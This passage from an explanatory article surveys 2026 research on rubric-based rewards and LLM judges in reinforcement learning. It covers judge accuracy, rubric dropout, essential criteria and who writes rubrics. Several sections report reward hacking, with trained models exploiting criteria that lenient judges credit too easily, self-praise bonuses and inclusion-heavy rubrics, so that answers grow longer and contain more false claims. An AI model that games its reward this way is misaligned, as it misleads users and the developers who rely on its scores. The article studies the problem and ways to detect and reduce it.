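| Overall mark only | 80.0 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 54.4 | 72.2 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 84.7 | 68.3 | 76.5 |
| Rubric, overall mark and programs | 85.1 | 71.0 | 78.1 |

With the stronger judge, the rubric alone did worse than no rubric. The judge still needed to assess the answer as a whole, partly because scoring criteria one at a time misses how the parts of an answer fit together. The weaker judge benefited more from explicit criteria. The programs hardly changed the stronger judge's average but helped where instructions were exact. In a separate test on 100 prompts with 16 answers each, the top-scoring answer met every checkable requirement 69.5% of the time with the programs and 48.0% without them.

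Weng and colleagues also used the reward to train a seven-billion-parameter model, and compared the result with training on the Skywork reward model.

| Test | Before training | Skywork reward model | Full written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 57.1 | 56.1 | 69.2 |
| Writing (WritingBench, scored by GPT-4.1) | 50.4 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

Training with the written reward improved the model's ability to follow exact instructions much more than training with the reward learned from comparisons. For writing, where a formula is hardest to state, the learned reward did almost as well as the written one.

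During this training, α falls steadily from 1 to 0. The researchers reason that answers to a prompt become more alike in overall quality, so the overall mark distinguishes less between them. They did not test other schedules. By the end, the reward does not account for faults that neither the rubric nor the programs check for.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging result for rubrics written from prompts alone. The researchers, at Meta, had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from JudgeBench and from a second benchmark of people's choices on Chatbot Arena.

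| How GPT-4o judged | JudgeBench | People's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| With a rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| With a rubric written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| With a refined rubric | 73.3% | 73.7% |

To refine a rubric, a model first looks at eight sample answers. If more than two meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate good answers from bad, so the model splits it. For the tenant, "gives practical advice" might become "says what to do if the landlord doesn't reply". The procedure then discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger one's, removes near-duplicates, and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other.

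Weng's rubrics did better than Shen's unrefined ones, perhaps because the newer GPT-5 wrote them. But with Weng's stronger judge, they also lowered accuracy when used alone.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

During training, a model learns to exploit any criterion that the judge credits too easily. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with rubrics that other models had generated. The judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger but much more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

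Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the new credits were worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejected the last two, the share would be 50%.

| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
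| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for things the panel did not find in the answers. Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced a similar rise. The results were also similar on HealthBench, an outside test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B mostly kept improving.

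The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge credited it when the answer met only some of them, such as crediting "send a dated letter and keep a copy" when the answer mentioned only the letter. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated, or a claim without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered only the right topic or a related idea. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single ones would presumably prevent some mistakes of the first kind with either judge.

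Some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved, because in a separate check against medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did. But counting only unanimous rejections keeps the figures low. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to tell when to stop. They have the policy write some answers with the rubric provided, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer the same way without being given the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer training on a rubric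 could therefore detect the peak without outside judgements, which was not possible using the reward model's score in Gao's experiments.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) raised a judge's scores for responses with features such as self-praise or particular words. The policy learned to exploit this bonus in six of eight settings.

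### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training made the answers more complete (up 1.07) but less factually correct (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91), and their overall quality fell by 1.02.

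Quality fell about twice as much in the models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It fell least in the science model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, but even that model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to avoiding something or to being correct. With those weights, an answer that meets another tenth of the inclusion criteria gains 9 points out of 100, more than it would lose by failing every criterion for avoiding faults or being correct. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The medical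 model's answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics gave more weight to avoiding faults, but still only 22.5%. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, because the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

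The panel also relied on written criteria when it judged without the rubrics. Its instructions asked for scores on five qualities, including conciseness, and stated that a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. Someone who cared more about thoroughness could have written instructions that favoured the trained model. But that would not excuse the model's false claims, because few people who ask a medical question would want more false claims in the answer.

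### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest a simple way to make a rubric harder to exploit. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, grade answers to other benchmarks. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, the scores Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while those GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%.

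They think part of the trouble is that the same criteria count at every step, and many recur from prompt to prompt. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can get credit for "well-organized" on all of them, whatever they contain. So at each step their software leaves out a random share of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%. It leaves out the same ones for every answer to a given prompt, so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many ways scores well whichever criteria are left.

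The table gives Claude's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout improved the late scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it only slowed the decline. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria ignored, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks barely differ, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. The researchers ran each setting once, and the smallest model's medical scores didn't improve with half the criteria ignored.

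Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If two criteria both measure clear structure, and the software randomly ignores each of them half the time, it ignores both only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and ignoring them together raises that to half, and this version did better in both subjects and at every model size.

Dropout cannot make up for a missing criterion. Averaged over many steps, it favours the same answers as the full rubric, so an invented law in the tenant's letter still goes unpenalised. Somebody has to add a criterion for invented laws or keep an overall mark in the reward.

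Another change addresses serious faults that the rubric does list but that other merits can outweigh. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), some criteria are essential, and an answer that fails any of them gets no reward, however well it does on the rest. If the tenant's rubric treated the warning about eviction as essential, answer B would score 0 and nobody would have to choose a penalty. Programs check the criteria that can be verified automatically, and a judge assesses the others. In tests on questions about images, the method beat training on the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The researchers did not test it on letters or advice.

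### Who writes the criteria?

Experts can write rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, but this takes a lot of their time. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified had about 26 criteria per prompt. At that rate, the 12,519 medical prompts they trained on would need about 325,000 criteria. At one minute per criterion, writing them would take one expert about 5,400 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes both expert annotation and training a specialised rubric writer as costly and difficult to scale. However, a rubric is more reusable than a comparison, since it can score any number of answers to its prompt.

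Models write rubrics far faster than people do. Weng and colleagues needed about ten minutes to get GPT-5's rubrics for 1,865 prompts. The main drawback is that model-written rubrics are worse. *RubricBench* (2026), which tests rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers, finds a 27% accuracy gap between judging with model-written rubrics and judging with human ones. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), attributes the gap to models' choice of criteria, which tend to cover surface features such as format and length and neglect whether a plan is feasible or safe. Giving the models more computing time does not fix this. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that models capture some of the general intent of human rubrics but miss their detailed clinical criteria.

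*R2-Write* (2026) reports a more positive result. Leading models scored 100 pieces of writing using model-written rubrics, and three experts who reviewed the scores agreed with them 90.3% of the time. But the experts saw each score and the reasons for it before deciding whether they agreed, which makes agreement more likely.

A developer could combine the two by having a model draft the rubric and an expert correct it. The expert could delete a bad criterion in seconds but would need more thought to notice a missing one, and missing criteria caused much of the damage in Mahmoud's medical run.

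### Do comparisons still decide which rubric is good?

Researchers mostly judge rubrics by whether they pick the answer that someone has already labelled as better. RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and *RubricBench* all work this way. Some researchers also use comparisons to write the rubrics. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with guidelines that tell a model how to write rubrics. Software then proposes edits to the guidelines and keeps the versions that agree most often with people's choices on about 2,000 pairs. The guidelines are explicit and anyone can edit them, but the human comparisons determine which edits are kept.

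Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, use only comparisons to train models to write and apply rubrics. They first had a model judge pairs with rubrics it had written, and most of these rubrics made almost no difference. But on 300 difficult pairs, rubrics that GPT-5 rated as good raised the accuracy of a judge based on Qwen3-8B from 61.0% to 74.7%, while rubrics it rated as poor lowered accuracy to 49.3%. Part of the improvement may come from the rating method, because GPT-5 based its ratings partly on how well each rubric separated the preferred answer from the other one.

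To get training data, Kawabata and Sugawara have a model write 16 rubrics for each labelled pair of answers and measure how each one changes its judgement. The measure is

m = log P(preferred answer wins) − log P(other answer wins).

Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a 60% chance without a rubric, so that m = 0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 80% (m = 1.39) counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% (m = −0.85) counts as misleading. The method keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair, then uses direct preference optimisation to train one model to write rubrics like the helpful ones. It trains a second model to decide whether to trust a rubric, and to judge without it if not.

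With about 5,000 comparisons, this raised the Qwen model's average over four benchmarks from 74.7 to 78.5, about the same as the 78.4 it reached with rubrics from a model four times its size. An older model, Tülu 3, improved from 55.0 to 58.3, well below the 70.4 it reached with the larger model's rubrics. So comparisons can teach a model which criteria matter, at least where the model can already write some good ones.

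Scoring with a rubric can also involve comparisons. A judge that marks answers separately often gives several of them nearly the same score. *RankBuffer* (2026) instead has the judge use the rubric to rank answers against one another. The resulting model scored an average of 3.83 points higher across four tests than the best model trained on separate scores. But the same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the tests, so some of the advantage may reflect that judge's biases.

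Judging a rubric by how well it matches human comparisons makes sense when people can see which answer is better, but it can mislead when they can't. The annotators in OpenAI's 2019 project preferred copied summaries to human-written ones. A rubric that penalised copying would have looked inaccurate because it disagreed with them, although it would have been closer to what the researchers wanted. Comparisons can reveal that a rubric omits something annotators notice, but not something they overlook, such as a repealed law in a confident letter. A developer who refines a rubric only by its agreement with hurried annotators may therefore delete the criteria that catch what those annotators miss.
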